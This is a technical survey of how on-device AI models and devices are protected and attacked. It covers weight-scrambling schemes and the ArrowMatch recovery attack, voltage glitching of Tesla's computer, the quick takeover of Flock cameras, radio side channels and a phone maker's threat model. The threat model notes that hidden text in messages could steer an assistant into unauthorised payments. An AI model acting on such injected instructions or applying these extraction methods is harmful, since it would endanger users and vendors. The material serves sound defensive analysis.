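TZ-LLM and ASGARD both exclude side channels from their threat models, though the review doesn't give the number of designs that do. In TZ-LLM, the normal operating system can observe how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the network's structure but not its weights. An attacker might also measure the chip's radio emissions from outside.

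### Protecting only part of the model

Many researchers have tried a cheaper method that needs no accelerator inside the TEE. Running a whole language model on the TEE's processor can be up to 50 times slower, so they scramble the weights and leave the heavy multiplication to an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). The TEE holds the scrambling key and does the remaining light work.

The weights form large tables, and each column can be drawn as an arrow with a direction and a length. Most of these schemes shuffle the columns, multiply each by a secret number, or both. The GPU multiplies the user's input by the scrambled columns, and the TEE then puts the results back in order and divides each by its secret number. The TEE's work is quick because it handles each result only once.

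Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows* (2025), found that neither step changes the direction of an arrow. This is a weakness when the private model was trained from a public one, because further training usually changes the directions only slightly. Their attack, ArrowMatch, compares the directions of the scrambled columns with those of the public model's columns.

Suppose a model has two columns, A and B, with two numbers each. The developer multiplies A by 0.5 and B by 2, then swaps them:

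```
public model:     A = (4, 1)       14°     B = (1, 3)        72°
private model:    A = (4.1, 1.2)   16°     B = (0.9, 3.1)    74°
sent to the GPU:  ? = (1.8, 6.2)   74°     ? = (2.05, 0.6)   16°
```

The attacker has the first and last lines. The arrow at 74° is 2° from the public B and 60° from the public A, so it must be B. The public B is about 3.2 long and the scrambled arrow about 6.5. Shrinking the scrambled arrow to the public length gives (0.88, 3.04), close to the private (0.9, 3.1). The attacker does the same for A, then corrects the remaining errors by training the copy on a small number of the protected model's answers.

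Real columns are easier to match because they contain hundreds of numbers, and two unrelated vectors of that length are almost always close to a right angle. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, the researchers measured a distance of 0.0006 between a private column and the public column it came from, and 0.80 between the private column and the next closest public one.

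ArrowMatch broke all five schemes tested, on language and image models, and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. Its copies scored on average 1.67 times as well as copies made only by querying a fully protected model. Copies made from completely unprotected weights scored 1.70 times as well as that same baseline, so the scrambling gave almost no protection.

The attack needs a public base model. A company that trains its own model from scratch and never publishes it would not be exposed to this attack, but few app developers can afford to do that. If the skin app's developer started from a public image model, an attacker could probably identify that model and use it for the comparison.

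Pengli Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each column by adding a secret mixture of all the columns to it. The TEE can remove the effect with one extra calculation that takes fairly little compute. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than querying a fully protected model. ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than full protection, though this was on an Intel computer, not a phone.

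Other teams have since found more weaknesses in partial protection. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical flaw in existing methods and proposes a replacement. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) presents attacks on designs that save time by reusing secrets calculated in advance. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing schemes sacrifice either speed or security, and proposes another.

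A vendor should treat partial protection as a way to slow thieves down, because attackers have had little time to test each new scheme. Partial protection exists mainly because TEEs lacked accelerators. If phone makers adopt something like TZ-LLM, which protects every weight and still uses the NPU, vendors will have much less reason to scramble weights.

### Watermarks: evidence after a theft

A developer who can't prevent copying can still try to prove it with a watermark, a deliberate oddity in the model such as unusual answers to a secret set of pictures. If a competitor's app gives the same unusual answers, it probably contains the same model. The developer can test this by using the app, even if it encrypts its files.

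Developers normally add a watermark during training, which doesn't help with the many models already in apps. These models are stored in read-only files, and the tools on a phone can't train them. THEMIS, a tool that Yujin Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, rebuilds such a model in an editable form and calculates the watermark's weights without retraining. An app store could therefore watermark models for developers who lack the expertise. In tests on 403 apps from Google Play, THEMIS succeeded with 81.14%.

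That figure counts models that THEMIS could mark, not proven thefts. A thief could use a similar tool to add a second watermark and claim to be the real owner, so the developer needs a dated record of the first one, preferably held by a third party. If every phone has the same version of the model, the watermark also doesn't identify who copied it. Suing a competitor is realistic only if the developer can find them and a court has jurisdiction. A watermark doesn't help against someone who studies the model privately to fool a nudity filter.

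### Whom the protection serves

TZ-LLM and ASGARD use a TEE to protect a company's model from the person who owns the device. In a data centre, by contrast, a TEE usually protects a customer's data from the company that owns the computers.

These designs can still benefit the owner. Malware that takes over Android could not make the skin app's model miss melanomas by changing its weights, because the weights are in the secure world. A company might also put its best model on phones if it expected the weights to stay secret, and the owner's photos would then not have to go to a server. But neither design adds protection for the photos, because an ordinary app still handles both the photos and the diagnosis.

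The drawback for the owner is that neither she nor independent researchers can inspect the model. Guyomard and colleagues could study Android's nudity filter because its model file was readable. Under ASGARD, the virtual machine starts only if the phone maker's lock on the start-up software is still in place and the model's provider has signed the machine's contents. The model then returns a label, such as "explicit", without the scores behind it. Researchers could still measure how often the model makes mistakes, but they would be unlikely to find a hidden pattern that changes its answer, because they would have to guess the pattern.

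Secrecy serves security as well as commercial interests, because it slows down people who want to fool the filter. But those people can still experiment on their own phones, and a well-equipped thief can try the physical attacks that both designs leave out of their threat models. A researcher who has a small budget and must obey the law may lose more access than an attacker does.

A vendor should therefore decide model by model. Strong protection makes sense for a language model that cost millions to train and that competitors want to copy. For a model that screens children's messages or diagnoses disease, the vendor should give the weights to qualified outside testers, even if it hides them from everyone else. It could also use attestation to let those testers confirm that phones run the version they examined. ASGARD currently uses attestation only to reassure the model's provider.

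## Opening the hardware: a street camera, a car computer and an AI chip

Neither TZ-LLM nor ASGARD protects a model from someone who attacks the hardware. How much an attacker can achieve depends on their time, their tools and whether they own the device. A passer-by might have a few minutes at a roadside camera. A car's owner can keep its computer on a workbench for months. A laboratory can buy a chip identical to its target's and measure the chip's radio emissions.

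### Thirty seconds at a licence-plate camera

Flock Safety, an American company, makes cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates for police and other customers. The cameras run Android, usually hang from a pole beside a road, and use AI models to find vehicles in the picture. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) reported 45 vulnerabilities in the company's plate readers, its gunshot detectors and the AI computers that support them. Gaines, a security researcher, had bought the devices second-hand.

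In a video, Gaines and the YouTuber Benn Jordan demonstrated the quickest attack. A button on the back of the camera can switch on a wireless network, apparently meant for technicians. They used this network to turn on Android's debugging connection and could then install any software, according to Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025). Waiting for the network to start took the longest. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* gives the total time as less than 30 seconds. An attacker could do this to a camera in use and leave it in place, so its operator would see nothing missing.

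Flock already knew about some of the flaws. In its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (Flock Safety, May 2025), the company acknowledged an open debugging interface and passwords written into the software, but rated the risk as low. It reasoned that an attacker would need physical access and some knowledge of debugging, that the cameras hang above normal height, and that they keep images only briefly. It saw no need at the time to fix cameras already in use, though it promised software updates and safer factory settings. In its November reply to Gaines, Flock Safety (2025) added that an attacker would need "intimate knowledge" of the hardware.

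An attacker can reach a high street camera with a ladder. Needing to know how the camera works is also a weak barrier when cameras are sold second-hand, because one person can study a camera at home and tell everyone else what to press.

Flock's better objection is that Gaines and Jordan did not test a camera in service. Chris Castaldo, the company's head of information security, argued that most of the findings would have been moot if the testers had let the camera connect to Flock's servers, presumably because it would have received updates. Van Pelt, a critic of the company, quotes this argument in *Trust Me, Bro* and accepts it, with the reservation that Flock had published no evidence of such an update.

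### Three weeks of traffic on one stolen camera

In September 2026 a hacker group called stegan0gram took down a Flock camera that was in use and copied its storage. Lee (2026) writes in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* that the camera was very probably in Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee. TechRadar reports in *Hackers extracted a ‘near-complete copy’ of a Flock camera’s storage drive* that the storage held about 1.6 million images and more than 27,000 video clips from 21 days. Flock had previously said that its devices stored images only briefly and held no decryption keys.

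The camera encrypted the images, but Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera, and what they found inside* explains that the hackers found the key in an unencrypted part of the same storage. Anyone who copied the whole drive could therefore decrypt the images. The hackers also recovered the camera's AI models. WIRED journalists ran these models on their own footage and found that they detected people as well as vehicles, though the investigation found no sign of face recognition. Flock called the removal of the camera illegal and said it had received no report through its official channels.

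Flock Safety states in a fact sheet that access to one camera gives no access to other cameras or to its cloud servers. The theft does not contradict this. *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a former Secret Service cybercrime expert saw no sign that the hackers had reached the wider cloud network.

However, the cameras share some secrets. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47823* (2025) records a fixed password in the plate readers' firmware, and ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) describes development Wi-Fi credentials that Flock left in the version it shipped. Anyone who opens one camera learns these secrets for every camera with the same firmware, though they still have to be near each one to use them. The key to the images matters more. If Flock gave every camera the same key, the hackers could read the storage of any other camera they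 took down, but not if each camera has its own.

### What Flock has fixed

*Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) summarises a test by the security firm Bishop Fox, which had access to Flock's source code and examined its products from January to March 2026. The firm found 36 issues and rated nine of them critical or high. By September Flock had fixed 24, including all nine, and Bishop Fox had confirmed the fixes.

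The most relevant fix adds secure boot to the older plate readers. Flock's AI computer had also shipped with secure boot turned off, which allowed an attacker to install altered firmware, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59408* (2025). Secure boot alone does not stop thieves from reading images from a stolen camera, although Castaldo presents it as the answer to that threat. It checks the software that the camera starts but does not hide data from someone who copies the storage directly. It protects the images only if the processor also holds the storage key and releases it only to approved software.

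Flock decided not to replace Android 8.1 on its first generation of cameras. Castaldo argues that Flock's engineers can write the security patches themselves because Android is open source. Van Pelt replies that some of Qualcomm's additions to Android are not open source, and that the last official updates for this version date from about 2021. Both points are correct, so Flock can maintain much of the system but depends on Qualcomm for the rest.

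### A car computer on a workbench

Tesla's driving computer, Autopilot, analyses pictures from the car's cameras on its own NPU. At the end of 2023, three researchers from TU Berlin gave a talk on how they had taken control of one of these computers with tools that cost about €600. The abstract, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), calls the method voltage glitching.

The computer uses secure boot, in which the first code to run checks the certificate used to verify all later software. A very short dip in the supply voltage can make the processor execute a step incorrectly, as Ledger's electromagnetic pulses did on the Dimensity 7300. If the dip comes during the certificate check, the chip may accept a certificate that the attacker made. The attacker's software then passes each later check because its signatures match the false certificate.

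The researchers gained full control of the system and could copy its code and the user's data. They also recovered the unique key that identifies that computer to Tesla's servers. According to press reports, they also activated a hidden mode in which the car drives without monitoring the driver. Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) had presented a different attack that August, on the car's entertainment system, in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*.

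Tesla introduced a new generation of the computer, Hardware 4, in 2023. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues found that it had no new protection against voltage glitching, although they had to remove more components from the board. They succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts on a single chip. At 33 attempts a second, that is about one success every six seconds, not counting the time it took to prepare the board.

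Tesla protects the model's weights in much the same way as TZ-LLM does. The car downloads them encrypted, and the decrypted weights never leave secure memory in the NPU. But the key that decrypts them passes through the memory of another processor on the chip, where the researchers could read it. With that key, an attacker can decrypt the downloaded file without accessing the NPU. The chip's root key appears to have stayed safe, because the encryption hardware loads it directly and never places it in memory that software can read.

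The identity key lets an attacker impersonate only one car, which Tesla can block. The weights could affect more cars, because those with the same hardware and software presumably run the same model. An attacker who opened one computer and copied the model could look for altered road signs or markings that would mislead other cars, much as a copy of SafetyCore's model helps someone fool the nudity filter on a stranger's phone. None of the recovered keys is known to let anyone control another car remotely.

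The owner may also have good reasons to open the computer. The researchers point out that Tesla's protection keeps owners and investigators from accessing camera recordings that could help explain a crash. A vendor could reduce this motive by letting owners export their own recordings, which it could do without revealing the model.

### Recognising layers by their radio signals

A chip gives off weak radio signals that change with the calculations it is doing. Security researchers call this an electromagnetic side channel. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) at North Carolina State University used it in *TPUXtract* to work out the structure of AI models on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Google development board and held a probe over the chip.

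A neural network runs its layers one after another, and each layer's settings affect its signal. For example, a layer with 32 filters (small pattern detectors) does more computation than one with 8. The researchers recorded the target model's signal, then ran their own test models, trying each of about 5,500 possible configurations for the first layer. They kept the configuration whose signal best matched the target's. They then kept that layer fixed while trying every configuration for the second, and repeated this for each remaining layer.

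The order matters because each layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. If the first layer has 32 filters instead of 8, the second layer receives four times as much data, and its signal changes even if its own settings stay the same. Testing every combination of two layers would take about 30 million test models, while testing the layers in order takes about 11,000.

Accuracy averaged 99.91% across 18 published models with 28 to 242 layers. The team recovered 14 models without a mistake and made small errors in the other four. In one, they identified a layer with 965 nodes as having 963. Recovery took about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for the smallest model and a month for the largest.

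The researchers measured that accuracy under conditions that favour the attacker. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones. The signal shows that this happens but not where the second output came from, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would guess the source correctly. A wrong guess would not spoil the results for later layers. The researchers could also load their own models onto the board, which many finished products would not allow.

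### Why weights are harder to recover

TPUXtract recovers a model's structure but none of its weights. An attacker who has only the structure still needs data to train the network before it can recognise anything. The paper therefore does not support a team member's claim, quoted in NC State's press release *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, that they recreated the working model or "a very close surrogate".

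In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are used in robots and cameras. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. The attacker chooses the inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how the total would affect the radio signal the board gives off, and compares the prediction with many recordings of that signal. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), this took around 15 million recordings over ten days.

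In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the method to tensor cores, the parts of newer Nvidia chips that specialise in AI. They also detected signals through glass, one metre away from a graphics card running a language model. That part of the work was exploratory, and they did not copy a whole language model this way.

Some of the same researchers have since explained why copying a complete model is so difficult. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find the key of AES, a standard cipher, but needed 5,000 to make an approximate copy of an eight-layer image network. Even 200,000 recordings were not enough for ResNet-18, a common network that they count as having 21 layers. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than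 ten million recordings.

Rounding is one reason. Many models use a 16-bit number format in which the values between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 10, adding a product of either 0.001 or 0.003 gives a result that rounds back to 10, so the attacker cannot work out which weight is correct by measuring that total. The data also tends to vary less in deeper layers, which leaves fewer differences to measure. An attacker who wants only a working imitation needs far fewer recordings than one who wants the exact weights. Exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions was still unsolved in November 2026.

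If someone did solve it, measuring one chip would expose the model on every device that runs that model. The attacker would still have no access to those devices or to the data on them.

### Tamper detection, unique keys and service ports

| Defence | Flock's camera | Tesla's driving computer | Edge TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper detection | Could erase the image key when someone takes the camera down, but would miss the button press | Could restart the chip when its voltage dips | Little use, since an attacker can measure a chip they bought |
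| A different key for each device | Limits a stolen image key to one camera | Limits a stolen identity to one car, but cannot protect weights that all cars share | No effect, because the attack needs no keys |
| Closed service ports | Would stop the 30-second attack | Little effect, because the attack uses the power supply | Would keep test models off the product, but not off a development board with the same chip |

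Tamper detection can cause harm. A camera that erased its key whenever its pole shook could lose evidence in every storm. The detector should react only when someone opens the case or tilts the camera far out of position, and it needs a small battery so that it still works after a thief cuts the power.

A car has to start reliably, so its computer can't lock itself permanently after a few failed starts. It could wait a minute after each failure, which would lengthen the average attack on Tesla's computer, at 206 attempts, from six seconds to about three and a half hours. An owner trying to break in could easily wait that long. Checking the certificate twice, at unpredictable moments, would help more. If each check failed independently at the same rate, an attacker would need about 42,000 attempts on average, which would take about a month with the one-minute wait.

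How well unique keys protect a device depends on where it stores them. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping them in the encryption hardware, as Tesla did with its root key. If a camera did this, no one could read a copy of its storage without the original processor.

To defend against radio measurements, a vendor has to change the signal itself. *TPUXtract* suggests adding dummy operations at random points, which would make the layers harder to match. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) protects the weights by training several versions of every layer and having the Edge TPU choose among them at random for each run, so an attacker's recordings mix the signals of different weights. The model's accuracy changed by less than 1%, and for most of the network the leak fell below the level that a standard test detects. But each extra version makes the model larger and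 slower, and the method does not hide the model's structure.

Open service ports are the cheapest of these problems to fix, and they can turn a physical weakness into a remote one. Some of Flock's other cameras had a diagnostic page without a password because the company expected only a technician beside the camera to use it. A mistake in the mobile network's settings then exposed the page to the internet. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes watching live video of a man rollerblading past one camera and then another. Flock corrected the network settings and added a login. Before rating a flaw as low because it requires physical access, a vendor should test whether anyone can reach the same function over a network.

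## Writing the vendor's threat model: one phone in four settings

A phone maker has to decide which attacks to defend against before it knows who will buy the phone. Suppose a maker sells five million phones with a private assistant, a language model that runs on the phone's NPU. The assistant summarises messages and calls, keeps a searchable index of the owner's photos and documents, and can send messages or buy things when asked. The maker trained the model itself and wants to keep its weights secret.

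The buyers include city commuters, journalists who risk having their phones seized, families that share a device, and people who install apps from outside the official store. These groups match a list in *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which the British security company NCC Group wrote for Google. The report names theft, confiscation, multi-user computers and third-party software as circumstances that change a device's risk, and leaves the details to device makers.

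### A starting list of assets and attackers

NCC Group also provides a general threat model for AI accelerators. The assets are the company's model, the user's data and the separation between user accounts on a shared device. The attackers are malware developers and ordinary users who want to alter the model, for example to remove its filters. They could attack the software around the accelerator, the stored data or the hardware.

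The entry on stored data is especially useful because it includes the databases that AI features build for searching. Our phone maker might protect the owner's photos but forget to protect the assistant's index of them.

The list of attackers is less complete. It leaves out thieves, police officers and relatives, although the same document mentions theft, confiscation and shared computers. NCC Group also bases its analysis of NPUs mainly on graphics chips. The comparison is often helpful, as with its example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, including what users had typed to a language model. But NCC Group assumes that an attacker who starts with the graphics chip would need physical access to the device, even though another of its examples is an attack on a phone's graphics driver by a program without special rights. The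 maker should assume that any app can try such an attack.

### The four settings side by side

| | City commuters | Journalists at risk of seizure | Families that share a device | Users of unofficial apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Bank and email accounts, identity documents, the assistant's summaries | Sources' names, contacts, unpublished work | Private messages, searches, health information | Other apps' data, login tokens, control of the phone |
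| Adversaries | Thieves and dealers in stolen phones | Police and security services | A partner, relative or flatmate | Makers of malicious apps |
| Starting access | A locked phone, or one snatched while unlocked | The phone for several hours, sometimes with the PIN | The PIN and many short opportunities | An ordinary app's rights, on many phones at once |
| Route in | A PIN seen beforehand, or a flaw in the start-up software | Forced unlocking, or a flaw in a USB or accelerator driver | The assistant's own search screen | A flaw in the NPU's driver, a request for another app's memory, or hidden text that misleads the assistant |
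| Controls | Secure element, theft detection, quick cancellation of login tokens | Early restart, no new USB accessories while locked, PIN before installing apps, lasting alerts | One-week history, notice of recent searches, quick deletion | Driver closed to ordinary apps, separate memory table for each app, confirmation that shows the real recipient |
| Left unprotected | Whatever is open when the thief snatches the phone | Everything the phone can display once the owner gives up the PIN | The past week's history | Undiscovered flaws, and data the owner lets the app read |

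The table leaves out theft of the model's weights, because anyone can buy the phone and attack it at home. The maker has to treat that loss separately.

For commuters, the maker should pay for the secure element first, because the other controls depend on the owner noticing the theft or on software that a thief can bypass using a start-up flaw like MediaTek's.

Android's threat model puts a police officer who has the PIN and a partner who knows it in the same class, T.P4, but they require different controls. The officer has equipment and a few hours, and may not care whether the journalist notices. If an alert stays on the screen, the journalist knows to stop using the phone. The partner comes back repeatedly and usually wants to stay unnoticed. A conspicuous alert could reveal to him that the victim knows, so the notice of recent searches should be somewhere she can check discreetly.

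Some controls that help one group are a nuisance to another. A phone that restarts after four hours without use is safer for a journalist, but a commuter's assistant could not summarise messages overnight, because after a restart they stay encrypted until the owner enters the PIN. The maker could restart every phone after three days without use and offer the shorter delay in an optional high-security mode. However, only people who know about the mode will turn it on, and an officer may treat it as a sign that the owner has something to hide. Controls that barely inconvenience ordinary users, such as refusing new USB accessories while the phone is locked, should therefore be on for everyone.

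### Which adversaries are practical

Huang and colleagues rate copying the model as practical. They rate watching it run as practical too, as long as the attackers use their own phones and can install analysis tools. Watching it on someone else's phone is much harder, since the attackers first have to take over the phone or break its hardware protection. The maker therefore needs two entries for this attack: a likely one in which an owner extracts the weights, and a less likely one in which an intruder reads a victim's data.

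The doubts raised in the survey about attackers who control the model's input do not apply to our assistant, which reads messages from anyone who has the phone number. The survey also warns that a malicious prompt or misleading content in an app could cause an AI agent to take an unauthorised action. The maker should therefore rate the risk from this attacker separately for each feature. It is low for photo repair, higher for message summaries, and highest where a message can lead to a payment.

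Another of the survey's judgements changes when owners install unofficial apps. An attacker can sabotage an app's AI by inserting malicious code into the part that prepares its images, then distributing the altered app. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to detect once the genuine app is on people's phones. But someone who downloads apps from an unfamiliar website may install the altered copy instead of the genuine one. The maker can verify its own assistant's signature at start-up, but it has less control over a banking app downloaded from such a site.

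The maker can leave some attacks out of the threat model. Researchers have trained models to waste energy, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports an increase in battery use of up to 21%. To do this to our assistant, an attacker would have to corrupt the maker's training data, and the effect would depend on the phone's chip. The maker can reasonably exclude this attack as long as it writes down the reason. Then, if it later buys a model from another company, it can see that the reason no longer holds.

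### Harm to users adds up

Each successful attack on a user does new harm, so the expected harm grows with the number of phones:

```
expected yearly harm = phones × yearly chance of attack
                       × chance of success × harm per victim
```

The numbers in the next table are invented. Harm is measured in points, where 10 might be a stolen sum that the bank refunds and 100 might be prison or the exposure of a source. For simplicity, each phone belongs to one group, though a journalist may also commute and share a phone with a partner.

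| Setting | Phones | Attacked in a year | Attacks that succeed | Victims | Harm per victim | Total harm | Harm per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 3,495,000 | 1% | 10% | 3,495 | 10 | 34,950 | 0.01 |
| Families | 1,000,000 | 2% | 80% | 16,000 | 20 | 320,000 | 0.32 |
| Users of unofficial apps | 500,000 | 4% | 25% | 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.20 |
| Journalists | 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 250 | 100 | 25,000 | 5.00 |
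| All phones | 5,000,000 | | | 24,745 | | 479,950 | 0.096 |

The average phone has about a 0.5% chance of a successful attack in a year. For a journalist the chance is 5% and the consequences are much worse, so a journalist's expected harm is 52 times the average. Yet journalists come last in total harm because there are so few of them. If the maker left them out of the calculation, average expected harm would fall only from 0.096 to 0.091 points.

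This affects what the maker builds. Suppose a one-week history halves the harm to families, which saves 160,000 points, and the controls for seized phones cut the success rate of attacks on journalists from 50% to 20%. Those controls spare 150 people but save only 15,000 points, so a manager who ranks projects by total points would probably postpone them.

The maker could prevent this with a second rule that no group's yearly chance of a successful attack may exceed 2%. Only the journalists are above that limit, and the new controls lower their chance to exactly 2%. The maker has to choose the limit on moral grounds, because the formula cannot supply it. A maker that sets no limit has in effect decided that many small losses can outweigh a few people going to prison.

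The expected total is correct even if the attacks are connected, but it is an average over many years. All five million phones in our example have the same NPU driver, so one flaw in it could expose every user of unofficial apps at once. The 5,000 victims a year in the table might be none in nine years and 50,000 in the tenth. NCC Group warns about this danger wherever many systems run identical software. Its example is XZ Utils, a widely used Linux tool in which someone had hidden a backdoor. The backdoor was discovered in 2024 and could have been a much bigger disaster, but many versions of Linux had not yet adopted the affected release.

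### A secret model is lost once

Theft of the model follows a different pattern. The first person to extract the weights can publish them, and after that it hardly matters whether anyone else succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that someone extracts and publishes the model from any one phone in a year, and *n* the number of phones. If the phones are independent of each other, the chance that all of them keep the secret is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of losing it is whatever remains:

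```
chance of losing the secret = 1 − (1 − p)^n
                            = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000
                            ≈ 99.3%
```

The value of *p*, one in a million, is invented, and it is possible even if few owners try. Fifty skilled people, each with a 10% chance of success, would also produce five copies a year on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%.

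Making extraction ten times less likely on each phone would still leave a 39% chance of losing the model within a year. To reduce that chance to 1%, the maker would need to reduce *p* to about one in 500 million. Selling half as many phones, with *p* unchanged, would reduce the chance only to 92%.

However, the independence assumption is doubtful, because every phone has the same protection. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a working method, and 50 people then use it, the average is still five copies a year, or one for every million phones. But the chance of losing the secret is then 10% in any one year, instead of 99.3%, and 41% over five years. The maker should not quote 99.3% as a forecast. It should ask a testing company how hard it would be to find the first working method, since this matters far more than the number of phones.

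Under either assumption, the maker should plan for the model to become public while people are still using the phones. It should not put passwords or keys in the model, or rely on the weights staying secret to protect users from hidden instructions. Extra protection for the weights is worth buying if delaying their disclosure has commercial value, for instance because the maker expects to replace the model within two years.

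### What defence research concentrates on

A maker will find much more published research on protecting its model than on protecting its customers from manipulated content. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* started with 260 publications and selected 61 that met its criteria, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences.

| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 4 | 27 |
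| Inputs altered to cause a wrong answer | 6 | 0 |
| Exposing private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks, such as side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Slowing the model or draining the battery | 1 | 0 |

These categories account for 43 of the 44 defence papers. Of the 44, 27 (61%) protect the model, though the abstract gives the share as half and the conclusion as around two thirds. Not all ten papers on private data help the phone's owner, because some deal with attacks that reveal whose data was used to train the model.

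The zero for altered inputs overstates the gap. The search for defence papers used terms that favour work on protecting models, such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "model protection", and omitted "robustness" and "adversarial training". Researchers have also studied altered images extensively without mentioning phones. The imbalance is still large, and the obvious explanation is that companies own the models and can pay to protect them.

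Security does not depend mainly on keeping the weights secret in any of the four settings in the maker's table. The maker could use the best published design for protecting the model and still leave the families' history open to anyone with the PIN. It should therefore budget separately for testing the assistant's history, alerts and confirmation screens, preferably with people who have experienced theft, seizure or abuse.

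### What EMB3D and PSA Certified add

Makers of embedded devices, such as cameras and industrial controllers, already have threat-modelling tools like EMB3D, which MITRE released in 2024. The maker records which of EMB3D's listed properties a device has, such as external memory chips, a debugging port or updatable software. EMB3D then gives the threats associated with each property, the evidence for them and possible countermeasures.

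This is a good way to find forgotten hardware threats, such as reading memory chips directly, measuring power use or radio emissions, and unauthorised direct memory access. But EMB3D groups its properties under hardware, system software, application software and networking, so the maker has to decide where to put the model's weights, the assistant's history and the danger of hidden instructions. The maker should also add a question about whether the NPU can identify which app sent a command, and whether anything stops that app from using another app's memory.

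EMB3D also doesn't take the setting into account. The journalist's phone and the family's phone have the same properties, so EMB3D lists the same threats for both.

PSA Certified, a scheme that the chip designer Arm and several partners launched in 2019, provides independent evidence about a chip's basic security functions, such as secure boot, protected keys and isolation. At the first level, the company seeking certification answers a questionnaire that a laboratory reviews. At the second, the laboratory tries software attacks, and at the third it also tries physical ones. PSA Certified has also published example threat models, including one for a network camera.

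A maker can write the certification level it wants into its contract with a chip supplier. For commuters, a laboratory test showing that the chip withstood physical attacks is better evidence than the supplier's assurance. But the certificate covers only the small, highly trusted part of the chip, so the NPU's driver can still contain a serious flaw, and the assistant can still follow instructions in a stranger's message. The scheme also concentrates on chips for connected devices such as meters and cameras, so our maker may not find a certified phone chip. It could instead pay a laboratory for similar tests.

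### What EU law now requires

The Cyber Resilience Act places new legal duties on makers that sell in the European Union. It covers most products that connect to a device or network. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* gives smartphones as an example, and explains that a device and its maker's software for it count as one product even if the owner downloads the software separately. The product would presumably include our assistant. The Act exempts medical devices and motor vehicles, so it may not cover a skin app that qualifies as a medical device.

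Makers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and their final report is due a month later. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that makers must also notify affected users, and that the reporting duty covers products already on the market.

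The reporting duty applies more clearly in some settings than in others. If researchers told our maker that police had broken into a phone through its accelerator's driver, as Cellebrite's customers did in Serbia, the maker would have 24 hours to report it. A partner who opens the assistant with a PIN he knows exploits no flaw, so there would probably be nothing to report. An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's protection of "sensitive or important data or functions". The article on reporting does not specify whether a company's own weights are important data, so it is unclear whether the maker would have to report a copied model.

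Reporting also creates a risk for journalists, whose adversary may be a government. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the notification goes first to a national response team, which forwards it to teams in other countries where the product is available. This can happen before a fix exists. But the 72-hour notification requires only general information about the flaw, and the maker can mark how sensitive it is. The maker should leave out anything that would help a reader repeat the attack.

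Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. From that date a maker must have a written assessment of the product's security risks. Under the text adopted by the European Union, the assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use, operating environment, the assets to be protected and how long people will use the product. Much of this is already in the four-setting table. The Commission prescribes no method, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

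The maker must also check that other companies' components do not weaken the phone's security, and handle security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as it expects people to use the phone if that is shorter. It cannot do either well if its chip supplier takes months to send a patch, as Qualcomm did, so it should set patch deadlines in its supply contracts.

The Act also limits what a maker can exclude. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* discusses the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026. Under this guidance, a company cannot show that it has dealt with a risk adequately by citing only cost or its own tolerance for risk, and a vague warning to customers cannot replace a missing protection. Phone loss and theft are foreseeable, so our maker could not simply write "physical attacks are out of scope". It could more plausibly exclude attackers who open the chip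 in a laboratory, if it explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

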